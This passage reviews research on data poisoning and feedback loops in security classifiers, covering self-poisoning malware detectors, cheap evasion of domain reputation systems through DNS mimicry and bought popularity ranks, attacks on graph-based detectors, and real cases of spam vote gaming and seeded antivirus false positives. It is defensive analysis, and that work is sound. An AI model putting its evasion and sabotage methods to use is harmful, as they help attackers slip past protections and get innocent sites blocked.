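where λ is the share that A should get, here 10/21, and κ is the total weight of reports divided by the weighted difference in discoveries, here 0.21*w* / (0.01(1 − *w*)). The rest of the visits go to B:

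| Weight on reports | Share of visits to B (the correct share is 52%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |

Even a small weight on independent reports prevents total lock-in, but a weight of 1% still leaves a very large error. When reports and discoveries are weighted equally, larger differences between the neighbourhoods leave more distortion. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods using estimates of drug use, and the correct share of patrols for the first was 56.7%. The simulated urn sent every patrol there when it used discoveries alone. With equal weights, it came closer to the correct share but did not reach it.

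Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discounting discoveries according to how often the officer visits each area. If 90% of visits go to A, the system discards 90% of the crimes found there and only 10% of those found in B. Areas with equal crime then contribute equally to the urn. The correction filters the prediction software's inputs without changing the software itself. They tested it on PredPol, a commercial policing system, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs, while the corrected ones stayed around the right ratio but were very noisy.

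A domain scanner could use the same correction if its operator recorded why it examined each domain. But the method assumes that discoveries reflect the true rate wherever the officer goes, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail otherwise. If a classifier misses every page from a new kit, reweighting its detections can't recover them.

### A malware detector that poisoned itself

The clearest experiments on models that retrain on their own wrong labels come from malware detection, where researchers can replay years of dated files and compare a model's labels with the true ones. Files differ from domains (a file's contents don't change after someone labels it, for example), but the retraining problem is the same.

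*DroidEvolver* (2019) describes an Android malware detector that updates itself without true labels or human help after its initial training. Five linear models vote on each new app. The system uses the result as a pseudo-label and updates any model that has drifted from the others. This should work as long as most of the five are right. If most of them make the same mistake, the update trains any model that disagreed to make it too.

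Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, repeated the evaluation after removing several sources of bias. They found flaws in how the system generated and used its pseudo-labels. Its performance soon began to fall without any attack because of self-poisoning, in which a model gets worse by training on its own wrong labels.

One bias was the high share of malware. The original dataset had 33,294 benign apps and 34,722 malicious ones, so about half were malware, far more than a detector would normally encounter. This hides the base-rate problem, which is that the rarer malware is, the larger the share of "malware" labels that are wrong. If a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of benign apps, about 1% of its "malware" labels are wrong when half of all apps are malicious, but about 21% are wrong when only 4% are.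 A successor trained on those labels then learns from much worse data.

Kan and colleagues built a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, and tested how much pseudo-label noise the updates could tolerate. They still considered pseudo-labels promising but warned that negative feedback loops and self-poisoning can have "catastrophic effects on performance".

The sturdier version also struggled in later tests. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) ran it on five malware datasets, and on every one it did worse than the best model they had trained once and never updated. On EMBER, a set of Windows files, it flagged 24.9% of the harmless files, against 3.6% for a frozen model using XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method. Adaptive Random Forest, another self-updating method, reached saturation, calling nearly everything malware and flagging 91.8% of the harmless files. Alam and colleagues attribute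 both failures to self-poisoning and to settings that worked poorly on this dataset. Both methods also update without going back to their original training data, so they have no fixed set of correct labels to keep them from drifting.

### Why high confidence doesn't protect against wrong labels

Keeping only high-confidence pseudo-labels removes many errors, but it tends to leave the most harmful ones. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen class, and an operator using this defence might keep only labels above 95%.

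Suppose 100 pages come from the new phishing kit. The model rates 20 of them as almost certainly harmless and gives the other 80 low-confidence scores, so the filter keeps only the 20. The training set now has fewer wrong labels than it would without the filter, but every label for this kit is wrong. The next model will probably score such pages as harmless with higher confidence, so more than 20 of the next 100 may pass the filter. In the loop model, filtering lowers the average gain but leaves the gain for this kit above 1.

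Confidence comes from the same model that made the mistake, and it reflects how closely a new example resembles the old training data. Drift makes that resemblance less informative. If a phisher copies the features of harmless pages, the model will confidently label the phishing pages as harmless.

Many models are also overconfident to begin with. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are right. Alam and colleagues found that their basic XGBoost model was notably overconfident on Android apps, so more than 5% of the predictions accepted at a 95% confidence threshold would have been wrong.

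A strict threshold also discards the new examples that the model most needs. Malware changes faster than benign software because its authors are trying to avoid detection, so models are less confident about it. When Alam and colleagues applied their strict benign threshold to both classes, the share of malware missed rose from 21.4% to 25.1% for a neural network and from 26.6% to 31.2% for a random forest. The false positive rate fell slightly, as expected.

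### How far better pseudo-labels help

ADAPT, the method that Alam and colleagues propose, uses a separate threshold for each class and adjusts it every month. The new threshold is

τ(new) = λμ + (1 − λ)τ

where τ is the starting threshold, μ is the model's average confidence this month in the examples it assigns to that class, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the threshold follows that average. If the malware threshold starts at 0.70, average confidence is 0.60 and λ is 0.5, the new threshold is 0.65. As drift makes the model less sure about malware, ADAPT becomes more willing to learn from its uncertain guesses.

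To improve calibration, ADAPT also trains on blends of two random examples and their labels. In models that accept fractional labels, a blend of 70% malware and 30% benign gets the label 0.7, which discourages extreme probabilities. ADAPT also creates examples by swapping some feature values between examples of the same class, and keeps only those that the current model still assigns to that class. Every retraining includes the original data with their true labels, so the new model never trains only on its own guesses.

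Alam and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect detector. For each dataset, the table shows the model type that did best with ADAPT.

| Dataset and model | Never updated | With ADAPT | Retrained on true labels | DroidEvolver++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android), XGBoost | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 | 34.7 |
| APIGraph (Android), neural network | 57.0 | 76.8 | 89.0 | 42.3 |
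| BODMAS (Windows), XGBoost | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 90.8 |
| EMBER (Windows), XGBoost | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 76.9 |
| PDF files, random forest | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 60.8 |

These results show that self-labelling doesn't have to end in collapse. The comparison is reasonably fair, since every method got 200 random searches for good settings. ADAPT helped most on the two Android datasets, where drift was worst, but it also stayed furthest behind models trained on true labels there. With ADAPT, XGBoost still missed 56.6% of the malware in Drebin. On EMBER and the PDF files, ADAPT beat the true-label models, probably because they didn't get the extra blended and altered examples. On four of the datasets, the researchers also chose the settings using correctly labelled data from after the initial training period, which an operator with no new labels wouldn't have.

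The wrong labels that remained were mostly benign apps labelled as malware. The tuned thresholds were at least 0.96 for benign labels but only 0.63 to 0.70 for malware. On APIGraph, which covers more than five years of test data, this kind of error got worse over time, especially after the fourth year, and XGBoost's false positive rate was 2.26% with ADAPT, compared with 0.97% without it. Insomnia, another self-training method, performed well on the same data for about two years and then declined sharply, so a few good months of testing are weak evidence that a loop is stable.

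Alam and colleagues defend the low malware threshold by arguing that benign apps have no reason to evade detection. That argument makes sense for apps but is weaker for domains, where someone may want to sabotage a competitor. Accepting "harmful" labels at 65% confidence could make such sabotage easier.

*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) uses the new files earlier to try to get better pseudo-labels. The system, built for Windows malware, converts each file into a small greyscale image and first trains on old labelled files and new unlabelled ones together. This training favours features that look the same in both groups and still help to tell the classes apart. The system then keeps a pseudo-label only if the model is confident and the file lies close to others in its predicted class. A separate model learns from the labels that are kept, and it can use a map of each program's possible execution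 paths instead of the image.

The distance check addresses part of the confidence problem, because it can reject a file that scores high but looks unlike the rest of its class. Across three datasets, the selection step raised accuracy by 14% on average while keeping more than 55% of the new files. On Windows malware from March to December 2024, where 27% to 50% of each month's malware families hadn't appeared the month before, LFreeDA improved accuracy by up to 12.6% over a model with no adaptation. It came within 4% of a model trained on true labels and matched an earlier method that had true labels for 300 of the new files.

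LFreeDA did less well on the MalwareDrift dataset, where some classes had very few examples. Li and Bertino found that it works best with at least 244 examples of each class, and it assumes that the new data contain the same classes as the old. A new phishing kit would have fewer than 244 examples in its early days, when a wrong label has the most time to spread. Li and Bertino's monthly schedule also makes the loop unusually weak, because files from earlier months already have true labels. A wrong pseudo-label would last only until analysts labeled the file. Google's classifier had no such routine check for most of its pages.

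Other designs rely on a person for some examples. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (2020) describes a system that quarantines files it is likely to misclassify until an expert can analyse them, which keeps doubtful guesses out of the training data but takes up the expert's time. Alam and colleagues combined the two approaches, using 50 true labels a month and pseudo-labels for the rest. On Drebin, XGBoost scored 62.5 with 50 randomly chosen labels and 81.3 when the 50 went to the apps it was least sure about. Adding ADAPT raised that only to 81.7. The last two scores exceed the 68.3 that XGBoost reached in the table when retrained on true labels, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Within this one, the choice of which apps to label mattered far more than the pseudo-labels did.

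Checking only the least certain examples still misses confident mistakes, which an attacker would try to produce. Alam and colleagues didn't test ADAPT against poisoning, and they describe defence against targeted poisoning of pseudo-labels as an open problem.

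## Which signals in a domain reputation system can outsiders influence?

To poison a reputation system, an attacker has to change a feature that the system measures or a label that the operator uses. Changing a feature affects how the current model scores a domain, while changing a label affects what the next model learns. When a system retrains on its own verdicts, changing a feature can also change a label.

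The difficulty depends largely on who controls the signal.

| Who controls it | Signals | Cost to an outsider | What a change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain's owner | DNS records, the name, length of registration | Free to about $60 per domain | Mostly features |
| The public | Lookups, links, user reports, submitted files | Often free; about $10 for a better popularity rank | Features and labels |
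| Other domains | Shared addresses and similar names | Often free | Features, plus labels if the operator spreads verdicts between neighbours |
| The operator | Thresholds, staff reviews, choice of data sources | An outsider would have to break in or deceive staff | Features and labels |

DNS lets a domain's owner publish a record pointing to any address, without the consent of whoever uses that address. A malicious domain can therefore appear to share servers with a respectable one. Owners can't backdate a registration, but they can wait for a domain to age or buy an expired one that still has a good reputation. Such purchases can also affect labels. When Galloway and colleagues collected benign examples from business listings, they found that advertising companies with poor reputations had bought many of the expired domains. After removing these and other doubtful entries, they kept 84,000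 of the 118,000 domains.

The public can influence popularity lists, which count different kinds of public activity. According to *DomainHarvester* (2024), Cisco Umbrella counts DNS queries, Majestic counts web links, and Google's CrUX uses data from people browsing with Chrome. Tranco, the list researchers use most, averages five such rankings over 30 days, as *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) explains. The averaging slows an attacker down, but a domain can climb Tranco without doing well on all five. Many operators use a domain's rank as a feature and also take their benign examples from the top of the list, so popularity can affect both features and labels. The Aisuru botnet has manipulated one such ranking, and spammers have cast fraudulent votes on mail.

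Reports from the public mostly affect labels. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) examines three free blocklists that experts maintain with input from the community. Some services also read published threat reports automatically, so a false report could mislead them. *AuthRank* (2025) proposes scoring sources by credibility. In its invented example, a supposed security chief blogs that a flagged domain only delivers updates for a browser extension.

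**Other domains.** A site's owner has little say over who else uses the same servers. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026), the two busiest addresses each hosted more than 230,000 malicious domains. Eight of the ten busiest belonged to Cloudflare, whose servers also serve many harmless sites. Neighbours are still informative. *MANTIS* (Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues, 2025) found that 6.3% of domains near addresses that had recently hosted malicious domains were malicious, compared with 0.2% of a general sample. But the other 94% or so of those nearby domains weren't known to be malicious.

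Outsiders can't directly change a threshold or a reviewer's decision, but they can influence many of the data sources that the system's operator chooses. The operator also decides how long that influence lasts, because a misleading DNS record that a domain owner publishes for a day can affect the domain's features for as long as the operator keeps its DNS history.

### What $10 and two weeks can change

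Galloway and colleagues made the most complete measurement of what these changes cost and achieve. Commercial systems are closed, so they first built a reference model, a random forest with 43 features from 17 earlier publications. They trained three versions on different data:

- A version using only free data caught 98.4% of harmful domains and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless ones.
- Adding a security company's list of malicious domains, at a cost of about $500,000, improved these figures to 99.12% and 1.33%. The researchers used this version for their main attacks.
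- Replacing the free DNS data with an internet provider's traffic, which would cost an estimated $1 million to $10 million, gave worse results (94.5% and 3.7%).

The researchers tested two main classes of attack. In mimicry, a malicious domain copies some of a reputable domain's DNS records while continuing to work. This can succeed because popular sites tend to have large networks with many neighbours, and few malicious domains do. In popularity manipulation, the attacker generates artificial lookups to raise the domain's rank. The researchers also tried registering domains for longer periods.

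Each experiment used 200 malicious domains that the model had correctly flagged.

| Change to the domain | Share that evaded the model | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | 10% | $0 | Under a day |
| Registration for more than one year | 4% | $15 | Under a minute |
| Registration for more than five years | 6% | $60 | Under a minute |
| Rank in the top million | 2% | $10 | Under 10 days |
| Mimicry and two-year registration | 60% | $15 | Under a day |
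| Mimicry and rank in the top million | 92% | $10 | Under 10 days |
| Rank in the top 500,000 | 100% | $10 | Under two weeks |

Most single changes raised the domain's score without getting it past the threshold, but two changes together often got it past. An operator who tested each signal separately would therefore underestimate the risk. The costs are for an attacker who already owns the domain. The mimicry results also depend on the attacker being fairly well informed, because the researchers kept whichever records raised the model's score most.

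The 100% result combines two findings. When Galloway and colleagues changed the 200 malicious domains' ranks in the data, all 200 passed as benign. Separately, they used artificial lookups to get test domains into Tranco's real top 500,000 within 14 days. Cisco and Cloudflare, whose rankings feed into Tranco, replied that they already knew their lists could be manipulated.

This changed a feature but would not have produced a benign label in the reference model. A domain could become a benign example in that model on popularity alone only if it was in Tranco's top 100,000 every day for 60 days. Nobody in the study tried to reach that level, so the $10 figure is not an estimate of what it would cost.

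Some newer designs still rely on rank. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) suggests that website administrators could block resources from low-ranked domains. It acknowledges that this fails against an attacker who can introduce a high-ranking domain, but predicts that throwaway domains will be ranked low or not at all in robust lists such as Tranco. That may hold for a strict cutoff, but one at 500,000 would let through a domain that someone had spent $10 and two weeks promoting.

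### The trials on a commercial vendor

Galloway and colleagues also worked with a large, unnamed security vendor. The vendor's system uses features similar to those in published systems, but it scores domains with expert-written rules instead of a trained model. The researchers registered new domains and put them in test malware with harmless payloads. The vendor recognised every file as malicious, but some of the domains passed. A vendor can't simply block every domain that malware contacts, because malware often contacts harmless domains too.

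Neither copying addresses nor raising a domain's popularity rank worked on its own. Popularity manipulation did work when combined with other changes, and the study's main result was that an attacker could evade the vendor this way for $10 in two weeks. A faster method, which cost $15 per domain and took about a day, combined a longer registration with records that falsely linked the domain to reputable nameservers, the servers that answer DNS queries for a domain.

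The vendor confirmed the nameserver weakness. Galloway and colleagues suggest giving credit only for a domain's current nameservers and checking that each one answers for the domain. These fixes keep the signal but make it harder to fake.

The researchers report a 100% success rate against the vendor, although they list only eight set-ups and some of those failed. Particular combinations worked in late 2023, but there were too few trials to estimate how often an attacker would succeed against this vendor today, or against others.

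Galloway and colleagues also measured evasion, not poisoning. They estimated the cost of changing a domain's features but did not test whether those changes could affect later models. To protect real sites, they kept their trials out of the vendor's historical data.

### The price of dropping a signal

One defence is to stop using signals that outsiders can manipulate. Galloway and colleagues retrained the reference model, leaving out a different group of features each time, and repeated the attacks.

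| Features removed | Harmful domains caught | False positive rate | Mimicry success | Top-million success | Top-500,000 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.12% | 1.33% | 10% | 2% | 100% |
| Popularity | 94.66% | 7.01% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Neighbouring domains | 97.33% | 3.27% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Network | 97.95% | 2.64% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Registration | 97.91% | 9.09% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

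Removing the popularity features stopped popularity manipulation from working but raised the false positive rate more than fivefold. In the researchers' DNS traffic, 0.8% of domains were malicious, or 800 in every 100,000. For every 100,000 domains, the full model would catch about 793 of the malicious ones and raise about 1,300 false alarms, while the model without popularity features would catch about 757 and raise nearly 7,000. Precision would fall from about 38% to 10%.

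That matters even more if the operator trains on its own verdicts, because about 90% of the new "harmful" labels would be wrong even without an attack, compared with 62% for the full model.

Removing a signal can also make the remaining ones easier to exploit. When the model used all its features, attacks using a top-million rank succeeded in only 2% of cases. Without the registration features, they succeeded every time, presumably because the model relied more on popularity. An operator who drops a feature therefore needs to retest the attacks on all the others.

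### Attacks on graph-based systems

Graph methods classify a domain partly by its connections, so an attacker can try to change those connections instead of the domain's own features. Chen, Nadji and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, tested this on their own version of Pleiades, a commercially deployed system. Pleiades is designed to detect malware that generates many possible domain names each day, as Conficker.C did. Most of the names don't exist, so infected machines make many failed lookups. The system groups names that the same machines looked up, and a classifier identifies the malware family from how the names in each group are spelled.

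The researchers tried two attacks. In noise injection, infected machines also look up unrelated names, which end up in the same group as the malware's names and confuse the classifier. In the small-community attack, the malware has its machines look up fewer names in common, so the clustering no longer separates them from other traffic.

Chen and colleagues assumed that every attacker knew the system's methods and could build a similar classifier, but varied how much traffic the attacker could see:

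- With minimal knowledge, the attacker had only public information and data from the infected machines.
- With moderate knowledge, the attacker also had traffic from another network, in this case a university with 8,782 machines.
- With perfect knowledge, the attacker had the defender's own data, which came from a telecommunications company with about 262,000 machines a day.

Before the attack, the classifier correctly identified 99.6% of 267 malware groups. After noise injection, it identified none, even when the attacker had minimal knowledge. The small-community attack worked in about 75% of the possible configurations, so an attacker who couldn't check the result would still have had a good chance of success.

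Noise injection was also hard to notice on most infected machines, because about 91% of them already made more failed lookups than 95% of the machines on the network. The extra lookups moved these machines, on average, from the 99.74th percentile to the 99.85th. The other 9% became easier to notice, rising from about the 70th percentile to the 89th.

Retraining the classifier on noisy groups cut the error rate under attack from 100% to an average of 7.3%. But the false positive rate for one malware family rose from 0.32% to about 1.6%, and Chen and colleagues warn that the defence covers only kinds of noise the operator has already seen. Choosing different clustering settings reduced the success rate of the small-community attack to about 25%. These experiments also measured evasion, because the researchers assumed the attacker hadn't tampered with the original training data.

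*Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) presents MintA, an attack on graph neural networks, which learn how to combine a domain's features with those of its neighbours. MintA coordinates changes across all of an attacker's domains, because a change that hides one domain can expose another linked to it.

An attacker can use MintA knowing their own domains and addresses, but not the target model's design or the rest of the graph. In the experiments, the attacker trained a substitute model on about 600 verdicts from the target and used it to plan the changes. Services often provide such verdicts free, and an ordinary computer can do the calculations.

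In one test by Nazzal and colleagues, the attacker controlled 100 known malicious domains, of which the target model initially detected about 93. Changing features of the domains' names hid 77% of those 93, and changing which addresses they used hid 60%. In another test, the best combination of changes hid 92%, but the model had initially detected only about 30 of the 100 domains, which were newly created and had no real attacks on them. Both tests are approximations because Nazzal and colleagues had no data on a real attacker's whole network.

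Simple anomaly detection barely helped. The researchers used a standard method to pick the 100 most unusual domains from a set of 4,000 that included the attacker's 100. It picked only two of the attacker's domains, and choosing at random would have found two or three. Removing suspicious connections from the graph also made little difference, although it worked somewhat better when the attacker had changed connections instead of names.

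### How MANTIS responds

Deniz and colleagues built MANTIS partly in response to these attacks. Each day it starts from newly reported malicious domains, finds others that recently used the same addresses, and trains a graph neural network to tell which of them are malicious. It does not use popularity ranks as features. Deniz and colleagues argue that Galloway's most successful attack may look stronger than it is because the reference model used popularity for both its features and its benign labels. Such a model can learn that popular domains are benign simply because the researchers chose them as benign examples.

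This criticism is reasonable but applies less to Galloway's model, whose benign examples also included the 84,000 unpopular business domains, than to many earlier ones. MANTIS caught 95.6% of harmful domains with a false positive rate of 0.5%, which suggests that an operator can do without popularity features and lose less performance than the removal experiment implies. However, the two studies used different data, and MANTIS was designed from the start to work without those features.

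Deniz and colleagues then tested MANTIS against address mimicry and MintA. Its accuracy stayed above 90% when the attacks altered 15% of the domains, and training on examples of the attacks brought it nearly back to normal. But overall accuracy can stay high even when an attacker often succeeds. If accuracy had fallen from 98% to 90%, and the altered domains accounted for the whole drop, more than half of them would have got past the model.

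Popularity still affects MANTIS through its labels, because about 54% of its benign examples come from popularity-based sources. To count as benign, a domain from the daily lists must appear for 30 days and have no malicious verdict on VirusTotal, a service that combines results from more than 90 scanners. These requirements should make manipulating the labels slower and riskier than changing a feature, but Deniz and colleagues didn't test this. MANTIS also still uses how often people look up a domain. They think a long history of frequent lookups would be hard to fake, but they didn't test that either.

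MANTIS may also have a feedback loop. It retrains daily and treats a domain as malicious if at least five VirusTotal scanners flag it. The researchers checked 1,000 of its predictions and found that MANTIS had been the first to submit 621 of the domains to VirusTotal. At least five scanners flagged 28.9% of these at the first scan and 64.6% after two months. The scanners classify domains independently, so this is much safer than training directly on MANTIS's verdicts. But MANTIS's predictions still influence which domains the scanners examine, and therefore which can become training examples.

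### Sabotaging harmless domains

Outsiders can use the same signals to make a harmless domain look malicious. Galloway and colleagues describe doing this by creating misleading connections in the DNS graph or by submitting malware that refers to the victim's domain. Customers might then be unable to reach the site, or security staff might waste time on false alarms.

The evidence for sabotage is less direct than the evidence for evasion. The researchers say sabotage worked against the vendor, but they base this on trials in which their own new domains failed to evade it. In those trials, test malware was enough to get an obscure domain flagged. They didn't try to sabotage anyone else's site, which would have been hard to do ethically.

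They conclude that the most exposed domains are those outside Tranco's top 500,000 with short registrations. A neighbourhood bakery's website could easily be one. *TagZilla* (2026), which extracts harmful domains from threat reports, shows why obscurity is a disadvantage. Its first filter can clear popular domains as harmless but not less popular ones, so a later step has to classify those from the text of the report.

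In principle, the bakery could protect itself by making the same changes a phisher would make, which would take at least $15 and three weeks. Galloway and colleagues think few harmless sites would do this in advance. Registering its domain for longer is legitimate and cheap, but the bakery probably doesn't know it matters, and faking its popularity would be dishonest.

A false accusation could also spread because many threat-intelligence services collect data from the same sources. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) tracked files containing marked domains as security vendors shared them. Sharing almost always led to action against the threat, although some vendors delayed the information for hours or days. Fast sharing protects people from real attacks but leaves less time to catch a mistake.

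Some harm to innocent domains may be accidental. When Nazzal and colleagues used MintA to hide an attacker's domains, the target model began flagging about 10% of the harmless domains directly connected to them, or roughly 7 out of 67. It also stopped flagging about 11% of the harmful neighbours, or 29 out of 266. If the operator used those verdicts as labels, the next training set would contain wrong labels for both harmless and harmful domains that the attacker didn't own.

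Galloway and colleagues recommend training on examples of attacks as a defence, but warn that many successful attacks could poison the retrained model and increase its false positives. Mimicry makes malicious domains look like harmless ones, so a model that learns to associate the copied features with malicious domains may also flag legitimate sites that have them.

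## Has this happened to deployed systems?

Since at least 2010, attackers have manipulated the signals that live services rely on, but none of the best-known cases comes with a measurement showing that a later model got worse. Calling a case poisoning requires evidence that someone manipulated a signal, that the signal entered the training data rather than just changing a score, and that the next model made errors it would otherwise have avoided. Outsiders can often see the manipulation, but the other two steps happen inside a company, which rarely has a reason to publish the evidence.

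### False votes on mail

In June 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut man, Boris Mizhen, and several others over a spam campaign against Hotmail, its webmail service. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Scarrow (2010), writing as Microsoft's general manager of safety services, alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate, so that Hotmail would learn to let it through.

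According to the complaint, as described in MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, up to 200,000 messages a day were moved from junk folders to inboxes. An associate of Mizhen then contacted Microsoft, argued that the mail wasn't spam, and pointed to the statistics on how many people had moved it out of junk. Microsoft accepted this and unblocked the messages.

If that account is right, the false votes could have helped spam reach the inbox in two ways. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* explains that Microsoft used its reporting programs partly to tune SmartScreen, Hotmail's spam filter, so the votes could have influenced later versions of it. The second way, which the complaint describes in detail, was through Microsoft's staff. Human review is supposed to catch a model's mistakes, but these reviewers apparently relied on numbers that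 the spammer had produced.

Gmail's reputation formula gives a rough idea of what 200,000 votes could do, though Hotmail may have counted votes quite differently. If all of a sender's million daily messages go to junk, its score is 0. If 200,000 of them then count as legitimate, the score rises to 20%. Gmail's example thresholds would send all of a sender's mail to spam if its score were below 5%, and 20% is well above that.

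Microsoft did not claim lasting damage. Scarrow wrote that Hotmail and SmartScreen continued to block spam from the scheme. The rest of the account is Microsoft's allegation, and Mizhen didn't respond to MediaPost's request for comment. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) reports that Spamhaus had listed Mizhen for years in its register of known spammers, and that Mizhen had settled an earlier Microsoft lawsuit by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop sending spam to Hotmail users. This history makes the new accusation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

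A month later, someone on an anti-spam research mailing list cited the lawsuit as proof that attackers were already defeating the protections on automatic reporting. Rsk (2010), in *An "ideal" false positive (TMGRS take 2)*, argued that the public heard about this case only because the spammers were heavy-handed and targeted Microsoft, and that subtler ones could perhaps go unnoticed indefinitely. Rsk offered no data on how many subtler ones there were, but the argument applies to every case in this section, since only attacks that somebody noticed could be included.

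Better evidence that false votes were widespread came the following year from *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011), a study of four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. The paper describes "vote gaming", in which spammers use bots to control hijacked accounts and have them vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes cause the provider to mislabel the spam as legitimate, so the addresses that sent it can keep sending for longer.

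Hijacked accounts are harder to spot than the new ones in the Hotmail complaint, since their owners may have used them normally for years. A detector that looks for accounts sending spam can also miss a bot that only votes. Ramachandran and colleagues developed a clustering method that looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. This suits the problem because a single odd vote is unremarkable, given that people misclick and disagree about what counts as spam, but thousands of accounts that keep marking the same senders' mail as "not spam" are hard to explain innocently.

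The method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Ramachandran and colleagues rated it nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which were built to find bots that send spam. At that false positive rate, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them, or about 15% of a list of 1.1 million. Closing every account on the list would lock out many honest users, but the provider would lose very little by ignoring their votes.

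Spammers could also check whether their false votes were working. Ramachandran (2011), in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, a dissertation that includes the vote-gaming work, reports that spammers were looking up blocklists themselves as reconnaissance. A spammer who can see when an address is listed can compare how long addresses stay unlisted with and without false votes.

This study answers the first two questions better than the Hotmail complaint does, since the votes were fraudulent and produced wrong labels. But the harm Ramachandran and colleagues describe is that spamming addresses survive longer. They don't report how much worse a filter became after training on the votes.

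### The attempts to skew Gmail's classifier

Google's clearest public statement on the subject is *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a blog post by one of its anti-abuse researchers. Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to throw off Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls this model skewing, an attempt to move the boundary that a classifier learns between good and bad.

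Bursztein's post describes these four cases as attempts, with no figures for how many of the reports reached the training data or how much spam later got through. People sometimes cite them as successful poisoning, which is a stronger claim than Bursztein makes. Gmail also combined several detectors, including a reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep-learning one, so skewing one of them might have had little effect on what users received.

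The same post describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several copies of an attachment, and included a hidden earlier copy full of reputable domain names to make the message look safer. This was not poisoning, because it changed the features of one message but not the training data, at least until the message was labeled.

Bursztein advises operators to keep any small group of users or addresses from supplying a large share of the training data, for instance by limiting how many examples each user can contribute. This advice gives some idea of what worried Google. It is sensible, but it works best against attackers with few accounts. If the Hotmail complaint involved two million accounts, 200,000 votes a day would be one vote per account every ten days, which is less often than many honest users vote.

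Another recommendation is to compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic before releasing it. This gives a company some of the evidence that outsiders lack, but it doesn't separate the effect of false reports from ordinary changes in spam between versions. To do that, Google would have to train one model with the suspicious reports and another without them, then test both on mail with trustworthy labels. Bursztein doesn't say in his post whether Google did this.

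Users also send false reports in the other direction. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and describes a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in Apple's and Google's app stores. Someone who wants a rival's shop on a blocklist has the same incentive, although an app's rating is different from a domain's reputation.

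Some attackers promote legitimate content with fake activity, either to hide which content they care about or to get an innocent person punished. Google had seen "countless cases" of this, according to Bursztein. An operator that penalises whoever benefits from fake votes can therefore punish the very person the attacker wanted to harm.

### Wrong labels that spread between antivirus vendors

Antivirus companies, which label files rather than domains, have long been able to see one another's verdicts on VirusTotal. In 2010 Kaspersky Lab described a test of whether its rivals copied its verdicts. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten to its own product, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days other companies were flagging all ten, and as many as 14 companies flagged the same file.

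Kaspersky accepted that some of these detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, broad rules that flag anything suspicious-looking, but concluded that copying explained others. The company had an interest in this result, since it was complaining that competitors profited from its work. But the test was well designed, because Kaspersky had made the files itself and knew they were harmless, and the ten it left unflagged provided a comparison.

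Of these cases, this test comes closest to showing the whole path from a wrong label to other systems' wrong verdicts. One false detection led to as many as 14 more. That number isn't a loop gain in the earlier sense, because it counts copies at different companies rather than errors in one system's next round. The test also doesn't show whether the copied labels changed any learned model. A vendor can instead add a single file to a list of known malware, which makes it wrong about that file only.

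Five years later, in August 2015, Reuters reported an accusation that Kaspersky had deliberately exploited the same weakness. Two unnamed former employees said the company had spent years tricking rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging important harmless files. By their account, staff took a common file, added code that made it look infected and submitted it anonymously to VirusTotal. They hoped a rival's product would learn to flag the clean original as well, and then delete or disable it on customers' computers.

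Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign. It said it was among the victims in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false detections. Microsoft, AVG and Avast had earlier told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to cause false positives in their products, but they didn't comment on the claim that Kaspersky was responsible.

Kaspersky and the former employees disagree mainly about who was responsible. Both agree that someone submitted doctored files and that antivirus products wrongly flagged harmless ones. For an operator deciding how far to trust shared labels, that matters more than who did it. The incident is therefore a rare case of apparent sabotage at scale, although nobody published the files, the models or error rates from before and after.

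### A botnet at the top of a popularity list

Popularity lists are a more direct concern for domain reputation. Researchers had already shown that an attacker could buy a better rank for a few dollars, and in autumn 2025 a botnet reached first place on one.

The Aisuru botnet consists of hundreds of thousands of hacked devices such as home routers and security cameras. In early October, its devices switched from Google's public resolver to Cloudflare's to look up domain names. By the end of the month, domains used to control the botnet were appearing in Cloudflare's public ranking of the most requested domains. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that these domains had repeatedly overtaken Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and at one point held first and third place.

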